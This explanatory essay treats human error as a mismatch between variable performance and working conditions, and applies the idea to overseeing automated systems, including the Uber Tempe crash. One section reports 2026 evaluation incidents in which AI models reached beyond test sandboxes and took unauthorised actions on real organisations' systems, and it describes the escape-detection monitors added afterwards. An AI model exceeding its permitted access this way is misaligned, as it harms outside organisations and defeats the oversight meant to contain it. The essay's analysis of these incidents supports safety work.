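# Human error as a mismatch between variable performance and working conditions, and what follows for the oversight of automated systems

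## What it means to call an error a mismatch

Human error usually means an action or omission that helped cause an accident. Much of the press, the courts and industry treats it as a cause and attributes it to something about the person, such as a pilot's carelessness or a nurse's lack of training. Since the 1940s, researchers in ergonomics (also called human factors), which studies people together with their tools and tasks, have developed a different account. People vary in how they do a task, from moment to moment and from one situation to another. This performance variability is normal and usually harmless. How much of it a task tolerates depends on the working conditions, meaning the time, information, tools, staffing and rules a person has to work with and the goals that compete for attention. On this account, an error is a mismatch in which someone's performance fell outside what the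 task tolerated.

The choice between these accounts matters in practice wherever an organisation has a person oversee an automated or AI system. If the overseer misses a failure, the organisation can replace the overseer or change the job, and its decision will depend a good deal on what it thinks an error is.

### Pilot error in the wartime cockpit

The standard early case comes from the Second World War. In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychology graduate, joined the US Army Air Force's Aero Medical Lab as its first psychologist. He investigated the Boeing B-17, a bomber that crash-landed unusually often. *State of science*, a review of research on human error (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), reports that the flaps and landing gear had identical switches, placed together, which pilots had to operate in sequence. While busy with landing, pilots were retracting the landing gear when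 they meant to retract the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch.

In 1947, Paul Fitts, a pioneer of human factors engineering, and his co-author Jones reported that practically all Army Air Force pilots, whatever their experience or skill, said they sometimes made errors with the cockpit controls. Fitts and Jones put "pilot errors" in quotation marks and argued that better design and placement of the controls would make these errors, and the resulting accidents, substantially rarer. Read and colleagues write in their review that the errors then virtually disappeared, but they give no counts from before and after.

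In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook reconstruct the plausible argument that accident investigators of the day made for blaming the pilot. The aircraft was flyable, other pilots flew it successfully, and the information the pilot needed was in the cockpit. The pilot was the person closest to the crash who could have acted differently, so it seemed obvious that the pilot was the cause.

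The weak point is the appeal to the other pilots, because we would expect them to succeed on either account. Suppose a confusing pair of switches leads to one wrong selection in fifty landings. Then nearly every pilot looks competent nearly every day, and the one who crashes looks like the exception.

Two other kinds of evidence can distinguish between the accounts. The first is whether the errors cluster in a few people. The answers that Fitts and Jones collected make it hard to believe that a handful of bad pilots were responsible, but "sometimes" is imprecise. A pilot who reaches for the wrong lever once a year and one who does so every week would both say yes, so the answers don't show how much pilots differed. The second, which is the stronger test, is whether the errors go away when the equipment changes but the people stay the same. This test is why the rubber wheel became famous,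 although the published retelling includes few figures.

Woods and Cook also report that most of the misreadings and wrong selections that Fitts and Jones studied did not end in accidents. Pilots often caught them in time, and an accident usually required some further circumstance. An investigator who sees only crashes therefore sees a small and unrepresentative part of the errors people make.

A case from 1796 shows that individual differences can be real and still explain errors poorly. The astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook that year because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Bessel, another astronomer, later found wide differences among observers generally. The method of the day required them to combine the sound of a pendulum clock with what they saw against the hairlines of a telescope, and people did this differently. Woods and Cook point out that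 dismissing Kinnebrook left the task as hard as before. Astronomers made progress by changing the instruments and the method. The mismatch account is therefore compatible with real differences between people, as long as those differences turn into errors under some conditions and not others.

### The word and the two views

The word "error" is part of the difficulty, because someone who uses it has already assumed a correct path and judged that a person left it. Read and colleagues trace the word to the Latin for wandering or going astray, and note that by about 1300 the English word could also mean wrongdoing or sin.

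Early experimental psychologists counted errors as a convenient measure of performance but had little interest in their causes. The phrase "human error" began to appear in ergonomics journals only in the mid-to-late 1960s. In the 1970s, after disasters such as the runway collision at Tenerife and the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, accident investigators who had mostly looked for broken equipment began to cite human error as well. By 1983 the concept had critics within the field. In papers for a NATO conference on human error, David Woods urged researchers to look behind the error to the design that induces it, and Erik Hollnagel went further, questioning whether human error exists as a phenomenon at all. Hollnagel wanted a general account of decision and action that would allow for performance variability.

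Outside the field, the older usage continued. Read and colleagues cite the common statement that human failure causes between 50 and 90 per cent of accidents, depending on the industry. They also cite the US road safety agency, which attributes 94 per cent of road crashes to the driver. Such percentages depend heavily on the stop rule, the usually unstated rule investigators use to decide when to stop looking for causes. People cite these percentages as grounds for replacing workers with automation or for tightening the rules on those who remain.

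The safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the two positions the "old view" and the "new view". On the old view, the system is basically sound and unreliable people undermine it. Woods and Cook list the remedies that go with this view: remove the person, retrain the others, urge everybody to try harder, add procedures, automate. On the new view, "human error" is a label for the place where an inquiry should start. The same person can hold ideas from both views. Fitts had shown that cockpit design produced pilot errors, but he also regarded human beings as the less reliable component. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) quotes him in 1951 on "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine".

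### Rasmussen's definition

Jens Rasmussen, who worked at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, gave the mismatch account its precise form by defining human errors as "instances when human variability is not within the span acceptable for successful task performance". Leplat and Rasmussen (1984) give this definition in *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents*, a paper on workplace accidents, and credit it to earlier work by Rasmussen. In March 1981, Rasmussen, Pedersen and colleagues called Three Mile Island a "man-machine misfit" in *Classification system for reporting events involving human malfunctions*.

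To describe an error, an analyst therefore has to look beyond the person and know how much people's behaviour varies in the task and where the limits of acceptable variation lie. Leplat and Rasmussen add that people usually notice and correct their own inappropriate actions before anything bad happens. A variation becomes an error only in what they call an "unkind" environment, one that does not allow immediate correction. Whether an act enters the accident statistics therefore depends on how quickly the person can see its effect and whether he can reverse it. In the B-17, for example, a pilot who feels a rubber wheel under his fingers can let go of the lever, but a pilot who learns of the mistake as the aircraft settles on its belly can no longer correct it.

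Leplat and Rasmussen analyse a road accident. A driver has to deliver a load, but his usual lorry has broken down, so he takes an unfamiliar one, which turns out to have faulty brakes. The lorry is overloaded. Roadworks have closed his normal route, and the detour has a steep slope he did not expect, where he loses control, fails to follow a bend and hits a wall. The human error in this story is hard to find. The driver may have driven much as he did every day, while changes in the vehicle, the load and the road made that way of driving unsafe.

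In other cases the person varied. *Notes on human performance analysis* (Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen, 1981) treats any malfunction as a change from normal, caused either by spontaneous human variability or by a change in the task. Rasmussen and colleagues wanted event reports to keep these apart, because designers learn quite different things from a random slip and from a psychologically normal reaction to an abnormal event. How often the mismatch occurs also matters. If many people fall into the same one, as the B-17 pilots did, there is an obvious case for changing the design. If it happens once, in conditions that people ordinarily manage, it makes more sense to ask what was unusual about the person or the equipment that day.

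Rasmussen traced mismatches to both the person and the working conditions. His 1981 classification lists "intrinsic human variability" as a cause in its own right, alongside external events, excessive task demands and a sick or otherwise incapacitated operator. An article at SHP Online, a trade publication on workplace safety, therefore overstates his view when it attributes to him the claim that external forces in the system cause all human errors. The article objects that on such a view nobody can ever be at fault, but this confuses cause with fault. One can hold that a mismatch caused an accident and still think that somebody, a manager or the operator, should have prevented the mismatch.

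### Skill, rule and knowledge

Behaviour varies in different ways in different kinds of task. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols* (Rasmussen, 1983) distinguishes three levels of behaviour, and this distinction is still standard. Skill-based behaviour is practised and largely automatic. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a familiar kind of situation and applies a known rule or procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no routine or rule fits, so the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works.

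The lorry driver can illustrate all three, although the examples are not Rasmussen's. Keeping the lorry in its lane is skill-based. Changing to a low gear because a sign warns of a steep hill is rule-based. Working out how to stop when the brakes fail halfway down is knowledge-based.

Each level has its typical errors. Johnson, in teaching material from the University of Glasgow, lists ordinary variability at the skill level. At the rule level, he lists misreading the situation, choosing the wrong rule and misremembering the right one. At the knowledge level, he lists incomplete or incorrect knowledge, workload and outside constraints. Hollnagel and colleagues turned the levels into a guide for analysts, who first consider whether the situation was routine, then whether a known procedure covered it, and finally whether it was so new that the operator had to work out a response. The guide's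 routine skill errors include acting on the wrong component despite a proper intention, which closely matches what the B-17 pilots did. They knew what the levers did, so a lecture on landing procedure would not have helped them.

The level depends on both the person and the task. Hollnagel and colleagues observe that the same activity can demand careful planning from one person and be habit for another. A driver in an unfamiliar lorry loses some of his skill although he himself has not changed, and he may do worse than a novice if he reaches out of habit for where the gear lever was in his old lorry.

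Rasmussen also thought that some errors are part of becoming skilled. In *Coping with human errors through system design*, Rasmussen and Vicente (1989) wrote that errors tend to reflect either interference between the different models and rules a person holds or the effects of the adaptive mechanisms involved in learning. The reasoning for the second is roughly that a practised worker is fast because she has dropped movements and checks that turned out to be unnecessary. She can find out which ones were unnecessary only by leaving them out, and she learns that she has gone too far when she makes an error. Someone who never went near that limit would not know where it was and would stay slow. Hollnagel later named this wider compromise the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off.

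If that is right, training cannot eliminate errors, because it works through the same mechanism that produces some of them. Rasmussen and Vicente therefore proposed that designers should aim to control the effects of errors and help people recover from them, rather than try to eliminate them. The argument is most convincing where a slip does little harm and the learner sees it at once. It is of little help where the first slip is catastrophic, which is one reason to let people practise in simulators.

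### Why the blame does not divide

Both the person and the task contribute to an error, but it is often impossible to say what percentage of the error is due to each. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose that a worker has to set a control to a target value. Her settings scatter around the target in a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with standard deviation s, and a setting counts as an error if it lies more than T from the target on either side. So s measures the person's variability and T the tolerance of the task. The error rate is the area in the two tails of the curve:

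error rate = 2 × [1 − Φ(T/s)]

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Four combinations are enough.

| Person and task | s | T | T/s | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady person, tolerant task | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.27% |
| Steady person, strict task | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.6% |
| Variable person, tolerant task | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 4.6% |
| Variable person, strict task | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 18.2% |

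In the bottom row, the task is stricter and the person is more variable than in the top row. Either change alone adds 4.3 percentage points to the original rate of 0.27 per cent, so adding the two effects gives 8.8 per cent. The actual rate is 18.2 per cent. The remaining 9.4 points, more than half of the whole increase, cannot be attributed to either change alone.

One could assign the remainder by the order of events. If the task became stricter first, it accounts for 4.3 points and the person for 13.7. If the person changed first, the figures swap. Averaging the two orders gives each side half, but this is a bookkeeping convention that there is no reason in the situation to prefer over another.

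An organisation usually wants to know how many errors a repair would prevent. Restoring the tolerance to 3 lowers the error rate from 18.2 to 4.6 per cent, preventing 75 per cent of the errors. Making the person steady again while leaving the task strict also prevents 75 per cent. In this sense, a manager who attributes three quarters of the errors to the worker and a worker who attributes three quarters to the task are both right, even though the two shares add up to 150 per cent.

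The size and even the direction of the interaction depend on how the error rates are compared. Measured by differences, as above, the two factors aggravate each other, because the changes together are much worse than the sum of their separate effects. Measured by ratios, they dampen each other. Each change alone multiplies the error rate by about 17, so two independent multipliers would raise it about 284-fold, to 77 per cent, but the real increase is only 68-fold. Measured by T/s, there is no interaction, because each change multiplies that ratio by two thirds. An analyst who reports that fatigue and time pressure "interact" therefore tells readers very little unless she also names the scale.

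The model is crude and differs from real work in important ways. It treats deviations as random draws, but Rasmussen and Vicente denied that errors are random events, and Woods and Cook hold that researchers can often predict the kind of error people will make, even though they are poor at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be. In practice, s and T are also not independent. A worker who knows that the limits are tight may slow down and become steadier, while a shortage of time can both narrow the tolerance and make the worker less steady. The model also fits the B-17 pilots' errors poorly, because they took hold of the wrong lever rather than missing a target value by a little.

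The percentages still don't work, because shares overlap whenever an outcome needs two things together, with or without a bell curve. If the lorry would have stayed on the road with good brakes, and would also have stayed on the road without the slope, then removing either problem would have prevented the whole accident. Each gets a share of 100 per cent, and the shares add up to 200 per cent.

An error rate of 4.6 per cent might come from a person who performs consistently in a task that allows little variation, or from a person who performs less consistently in a task that allows more. An analyst can't tell which from the rate alone. Rasmussen and colleagues made a related point about data from nuclear plants. To turn a count of errors into a rate, an analyst must know how many opportunities for error there were, and if the errors had external causes, the rate applies only to work situations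 very similar to the one in which they were counted.

### From doing the task to supervising it

Automation changes both sides of the mismatch. Once a machine sets the control, the scatter of a person's settings no longer matters, and the machine's settings often vary less. But a person usually remains, and her job becomes human oversight, which means monitoring the machine, detecting its failures and intervening. Her performance now varies in where she looks, how carefully she checks and how she interprets an odd reading. The tolerance depends largely on the time between the machine's failure and the harm.

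While the machine works, the tolerance for inattention is close to unlimited, and an overseer can think about something else for a minute without consequence. If the machine fails, that tolerance may shrink to seconds, even though the overseer has not changed. The same minute of inattention can therefore be harmless on hundreds of shifts and an error on the next, and a count of her past errors is almost no help in predicting it.

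The environment is also unkind, in Leplat and Rasmussen's sense. A pilot with his hand on the wrong lever can feel its shape, but an overseer who has missed a failure has no sign that anything is wrong. She gets little of the practice that teaches people where the limits are, and when a failure comes, it may well be one that no routine or rule covers. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge recognized this problem early. A designer who automates a task because people are variable has usually left them another task, and still has to find out how much variation that task tolerates.

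## Deciding where the search for causes ends

Suppose an overseer misses a failure and someone is hurt. An investigator can trace the accident back to the overseer, then to the designer who gave her the job, then to the manager who approved the design, and finally to the budget the manager had to meet. Each of these steps may be true, and nothing in the events themselves determines where to stop. In *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990), Rasmussen described how investigators settle on a stopping place, and argued that it depends a good deal on who is asking and why.

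### How a causal account takes shape

An accident is a continuous flow in which, for example, brakes heat up, a lorry gains speed and the driver presses harder on the pedal. An investigator describes it by dividing it into separate events with names such as "the brakes failed", each of which covers many occurrences that differ in detail. Rasmussen's example is the statement that a short circuit caused a fire in a house. Most short circuits blow a fuse and burn nothing, so the statement holds only for a certain kind of short circuit in a certain kind of house. People who live among wooden houses with open wiring accept it because they supply the missing details. People used to brick houses would ask what carried the flames from the wire to the building. How finely the investigator has to divide the accident therefore depends on the audience.

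The investigator also keeps unusual events in the account and leaves out normal ones. Nobody lists oxygen among the causes of a house fire. An account of the lorry accident described earlier mentions the faulty brakes and the roadworks because both were unusual. If the firm always sent drivers out in whatever vehicle was free, the investigator would see that practice as normal and leave it out, even though the accident depended on it just as much.

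The investigator works backwards from the unusual events and stops when information runs out, when an abnormal event is familiar enough to seem a sufficient explanation, or when a cause has an available cure. Human error often satisfies all three stop rules. There is rarely much evidence of what the worker was thinking, everyone knows that people slip, and managers know how to retrain or discipline a worker.

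Rasmussen's diagram of the lorry accident shows the result. It traces the collision back to the loss of control on the slope, and then branches. One branch leads through the faulty brakes to the unfamiliar lorry and the breakdown of the usual one, and the other through the detour to the roadworks. Breakdowns and roadworks are commonplace, so a reader feels no need to ask further. But somebody had released a lorry with bad brakes, and somebody had loaded it, probably in the course of a normal morning's work. Because the diagram is built from departures from the normal, it shows the overload and the faulty brakes but not the ordinary decisions behind them.

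### What the inquiry is for

Someone who only wants to explain the accident can stop once the audience finds the explanation plausible. Someone who wants to allocate responsibility must keep searching until they find a person who did something wrong and who was, in Rasmussen's phrase, in "power of control" over their own acts. Someone who wants to improve the system can stop at any link they know how to break, even an ordinary one. For example, changing how the firm assigns lorries would have prevented the crash as surely as mending the brakes.

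The law has traditionally held that people lack power of control when others physically force them to act or when they have a seizure. Rasmussen asked whether psychological conditions should count as well. How a person responds to an unfamiliar event depends heavily on habits formed in normal work, and there may be no time to think of another response. The lorry driver on the slope had seconds and very few options. Whoever planned his trip probably had more time, and could have delayed the delivery, split the load or found another vehicle.

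Planners and managers will therefore often have more control than operators. But their decisions are easy to miss, because they were normal at the time and lie on a side branch, where they shaped the conditions without being part of the sequence that ended at the wall. An inquiry into responsibility that follows this sequence will tend to reach the people with the least control first.

The planner is not always the better person to blame, because power of control comes in degrees and depends on what a person could know as well as what they could do. The planner has more options than the driver but knows less about the particular case. She cannot see the slope, and nearly all of the hundreds of trips she plans will end well.

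The point at which a search for causes ends shifts readily with custom, as two invented cases in *Human error and models of behaviour* (Massaiu, 2006), a report for the Norwegian institute IFE, illustrate. In one, a plant operator opens the wrong valve when the switches for the two valves are close together, the lighting is poor, and the operator gets no feedback. In the other, a driver passes a red light in a heavy shower while the left-turn light is green. Massaiu lists internal and external causes for both, but the judgement of responsibility in the valve case is that the workplace was "error forcing", while in the traffic case it is simply that the driver gets a fine. Massaiu meant only to illustrate the kinds of statement that an error analysis contains, and the contrast seems unremarkable because factories and traffic courts usually do stop looking for causes at different points.

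### Weaknesses that wait

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, called the side branches latent failures in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), and distinguished them from active failures. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, usually by someone at the controls, such as a pilot or a train driver. A latent failure, now more often called a latent condition, is a weakness that someone created earlier and elsewhere, in design, maintenance or management. It can lie dormant for years and does harm only when it combines with something else, such as a technical fault, an unusual state of the system or an active failure.

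The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, when somebody should have closed them. Reason adds that the crew was overworked and understaffed, and that managers were pressing hard for the ship to keep to its schedule at Dover. The ship was also trimmed nose-down because of an unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities. Each of these factors was necessary but not sufficient, so the shares of blame overlap, as they did for the lorry.

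Reason's account also explains why latent conditions accumulate under managers who sincerely want safety. Spending on production brings fairly certain results quickly, while spending on safety has no visible result if all goes well. When accidents happen, managers may blame careless operators and point to all the safety devices they have installed. Stopping the search for causes at the operator is harmful because it keeps the next latent condition hidden from the people who could remove it.

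Another reason to look upstream is that fixing an earlier cause can prevent more kinds of unsafe act. Poor training can lead to ignorance of the system, high workload or misjudged hazards, and each of these can lead to many different unsafe acts. Better training could prevent a whole class of these acts, rather than just the repetition of one. An investigator who wants improvement can therefore choose which causal link to break by considering how many kinds of unsafe act that would prevent.

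Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens" in the body, but acknowledged that the metaphor was far from being a workable theory. If investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident, he wrote, the idea would deserve the same fate as accident proneness, the largely discredited theory that certain people have a lasting tendency to cause accidents. This is a serious worry, because every large organisation has thin staffing or an outdated manual somewhere, and an investigator who looks for such a weakness after a disaster will find it. To show that the weakness mattered, the investigator would need to know how often similar organisations had the same weakness and no accident.

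Reason assumed that latent failures originate mainly in the decisions of senior executives. But executives have working conditions too, including competitors, regulators and shareholders. Investigators who stop at executives' decisions are also applying a stop rule, though it may well be more useful than stopping at the pilot's actions.

### What the percentages count

Reason supported his argument with data from nuclear power. In 1985 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events and found 387 root causes. It classed 52 per cent as human performance problems, 33 per cent as design deficiencies, 7 per cent as manufacturing deficiencies, and the rest as external, other or unknown. The human contribution is 52 per cent if one counts only human performance problems, 85 per cent if one adds design deficiencies, and 92 per cent if one also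 adds manufacturing deficiencies.

| What counts as human | Share of the 387 root causes |
|---|---|
| What operators did | about 8% |
| All "human performance problems" | 52% |
| Those problems plus design and manufacturing deficiencies | 92% |

The lowest figure matches the share for failure to follow procedures, which made up 16 per cent of the 52 per cent, and Reason probably obtained it that way. The largest group of human performance problems was deficient procedures or documentation, at 43 per cent, or about 22 per cent of all root causes. In those cases the person at fault may have been whoever wrote the documents.

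These are percentages of the 387 root causes, not of the 180 events. About 201 of the causes (52 per cent) were human, so it is arithmetically possible that every event had at least one human cause. If so, a newspaper could correctly report that human error played a part in 100 per cent of events, although operators initiated 8 per cent of the root causes.

With this much freedom, it is no surprise that published estimates of the human share of incidents vary so widely. Massaiu cites a review by Hollnagel of surveys from 1960 to 1990, in which the share ran from about 20 to around 80 per cent, and some later estimates reach 90. Work didn't change enough in thirty years to explain this range. The surveys covered different industries, and some counted only errors in operation while others included design, maintenance and management. Massaiu thinks estimates would still differ greatly within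 one industry and for front-line operators alone, because researchers do not agree on what "human error" means.

The US road agency's figure of 94 per cent is only the share of crashes in which the agency assigned the last event in the chain before the crash to the driver. But as Read and colleagues note, people have come to read it as the share of serious accidents that human error caused. A coder who applied the same rule to the lorry accident might well record, accurately, that the driver failed to follow the bend, but the statistic would omit the overload, the detour and the choice of lorry. We can infer little from the figure about how many crashes a better road or a better car would prevent, and even less about how many an automated driver would prevent, since an automated driver would also meet steep hills and bad brakes.

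### Judging with the outcome in view

Investigators almost always know the outcome, and this affects what they regard as an adequate cause. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short description of a little-known 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some readers that a particular outcome had occurred and told others nothing. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description. Those who believed they knew the outcome rated it as more likely than the uninformed readers did, an effect called hindsight bias. Fischhoff told different groups different outcomes, so the effect cannot be explained by the outcome being true.

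An investigator who knows that an alarm was genuine will tend to think the overseer should have recognised it as genuine. The search then ends with her, because ignoring an obvious warning is a satisfying explanation. Hindsight also biases judgements about planners. After an accident, the decision to run a shift with one person fewer looks reckless, although it may have looked like any other staffing decision at the time. Extending the search to planners' decisions therefore does not remove the bias. Fischhoff's readers were not trained investigators, so his experiment cannot show how large the bias is in a professional inquiry.

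### "Misconfiguration" in the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies had to explain failures in which their own systems, their staff and an outside contractor all played a part. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The company had been testing its Claude models on exercises in which a model must break into a machine on an invented company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In a small number of runs, models that should have stayed inside the simulation gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

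The contractor Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic had stated in its instructions that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. In August, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation, and OpenAI acknowledged something similar. All three developers blamed some form of misconfigured test environment. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, also identifies Irregular as the operator in all three cases. In OpenAI's better-known July incident, by contrast, its models broke out of an isolated environment through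 an unknown software flaw.

The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the outside world. Anthropic believes it was also a necessary condition, since none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. It is an attractive place to stop looking for causes because it is a familiar kind of abnormal event and has an obvious fix, closing the connection.

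The open connection explains less about why the harm occurred when it did. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so an open connection was far from sufficient to cause them. This kind of conduct also does not require a misconfiguration. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test where the institute had deliberately given it access.

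Anthropic traced the open connection one step further back, to a misunderstanding with its contractor. An investigator could stop there, since misunderstandings are also familiar events. But that would leave open who decided whether an exercise needed the internet, where they recorded the decision and who tested the result. The contractor, Irregular, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is sometimes essential for a realistic test. If so, an open connection was sometimes normal, and nobody could tell from the setting alone that it was wrong. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each exercise and agreeing on its assumptions with customers.

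Other questions concern checking. Anthropic listed checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including validating every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. Security was getting plenty of attention at the time. A company-wide effort that began in April had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A possible reason is that a test range containing only fictional scenarios may appear to carry little risk, according to the July statement.

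The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident then known dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had begun its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Casar's office found nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth and earlier incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first scan had missed. It discovered the set while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

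The contractor's account also stops at particular causes. In one exercise the invented company's name matched a real internet domain, and Irregular attributed this to "human oversight", meaning a lapse and not supervision. The news site CyberScoop used the phrase in its headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, although Irregular had written that most of the issues were due to internet access controls. Irregular normally checks invented names, but its initial review did not find this domain, which it said was not widely known. It also warned that new domains can appear after a test has been designed.

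Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that these descriptions imply a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing, and that only one of them can be the operative cause. The right repair depends on which one it was. Irregular proposes to recheck names continuously, which would help if the domain was new. If the domain already existed and the check was poor, repeating the check may achieve little. Irregular also reports that evaluations usually have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, but does not say who sets that deadline or whether it left time to inspect the set-up. Whoever sets the deadline has more control than the engineer who chose the name.

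Anthropic later extended its own search for causes. In its September assessment, it wrote that it should not have relied on what the models had written to make such strong claims in July about what they believed. The first search had ended partly because Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. After further experiments, it also attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It then looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its models' training and found no single root cause.

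The misconfiguration is as much a cause after the revision as before, since a sealed environment would have stopped a reckless model too. But the revision shows the risk of ending the search at the first fix that would have worked. If Anthropic had only closed the connection, it would have had less reason to examine the models, and they might have behaved the same way wherever access was intentional. These are still a company's findings about its own products, but METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks.

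In a smaller case from the August statement, the search for causes could easily have stopped at human error. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some of its training environments as faulty, and in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use. The search can also extend to the reviewers' working conditions. By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one the monitors flagged. In April it froze all changes for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which changes how reviewers decide, and trying to make the flags more precise, which would improve the conditions they work in.

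Anthropic also changed several of the conditions that led to the incidents. It moved high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation, and it asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. These evaluations are to run without internet access by default, and evaluators must verify this before each one. They must also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target will often look for another. Anthropic was able to ask for these terms in August, which suggests that it already had a good deal of control before then.

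The most interesting change is that evaluators should now tell a model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. If someone misconfigures the environment and leaves the connection open, the old statement misinforms the model, whereas the new instruction still applies.

Anthropic also built a classifier, a program that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That person has to judge whether the alarm is real in an exercise where, as Irregular observes, nearly all of the model's legitimate actions look like attacks.

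## Reconstructing what the person faced

Because investigators know how an accident ended, they can easily misjudge people who had to act without that knowledge. Dekker, in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002), warns investigators against becoming a "retrospective outsider", who looks back on events that seem to lead inevitably to the outcome and points out where people went wrong. He argues that pointing out these errors explains little and may not help prevent the next accident. A better account would show what the person faced at each moment and why the action made sense then.

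A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a demanding test of this approach, because the records are unusually detailed and the overseer's conduct looks hard to defend. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road when a test car struck and killed her. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to oversee the system, and she was looking down. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the drive from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account of the crash.

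### From recordings to reasons

An investigator can proceed in five steps:

1. Build a timeline from recordings, logs and physical traces. At this stage, describe what happened in plain terms ("she looked down for five seconds") and leave out diagnoses ("she was complacent").
2. For each point on the timeline, list what the person could see, hear and know.
3. Identify the goals that competed for the person's attention, including any that nobody had written down.
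4. Compare work as imagined, which is how designers and managers suppose people do the task, with work as done, which is how people in fact do it.
5. Ask why the action made sense to the person at the time.

The steps in a reconstruction run from facts that anyone can check to interpretations that others may dispute. A passage in the pilots' forum thread *Norfolk Island Ditching ATSB Report* recommends making this move gradually and leaving a trace that others can follow. It calls any such account a tentative story, open to revision, and quotes David Woods, who puts more confidence in a story that accounts coherently for all the known data.

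The operator's story conflicts with the records. She told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving, and that she was attending to the car's tablet computer moments before the crash. But the cabin camera recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the centre console. The tablet's log shows no interaction near the time of the crash, and her account with a video service was streaming a television show for the whole trip. We can't tell from the records whether she was lying or misremembering.

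In the fifth step, the investigator asks why the action made sense to the person, to learn whether others in the same position would be likely to do the same thing. This is easy to misread as an excuse, but an action can make sense to someone and still be wrong, as when a driver late for work runs a red light.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB's data give the following timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Operator |
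|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classified her as an unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
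| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second braking delay | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay still running | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its system had tracked her for more than five seconds but had repeatedly failed to predict where she was going. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still, and that a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane would usually continue along that lane. So although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the system did not predict that she would enter the car's path until it was nearly too late.

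Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to handle jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing this way.

Uber also had a reason for the braking delay: it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. If preventing a collision would need braking that was harder than 7 m/s² or built up faster than 5 m/s³, the system held off for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system would not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

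Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from her, travelling at 43 mph. At the permitted rate of build-up, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that started braking at once, within both limits, would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the build-up limit that Uber adopted after the crash, four times as high, the impact speed falls to a little over 20 mph.

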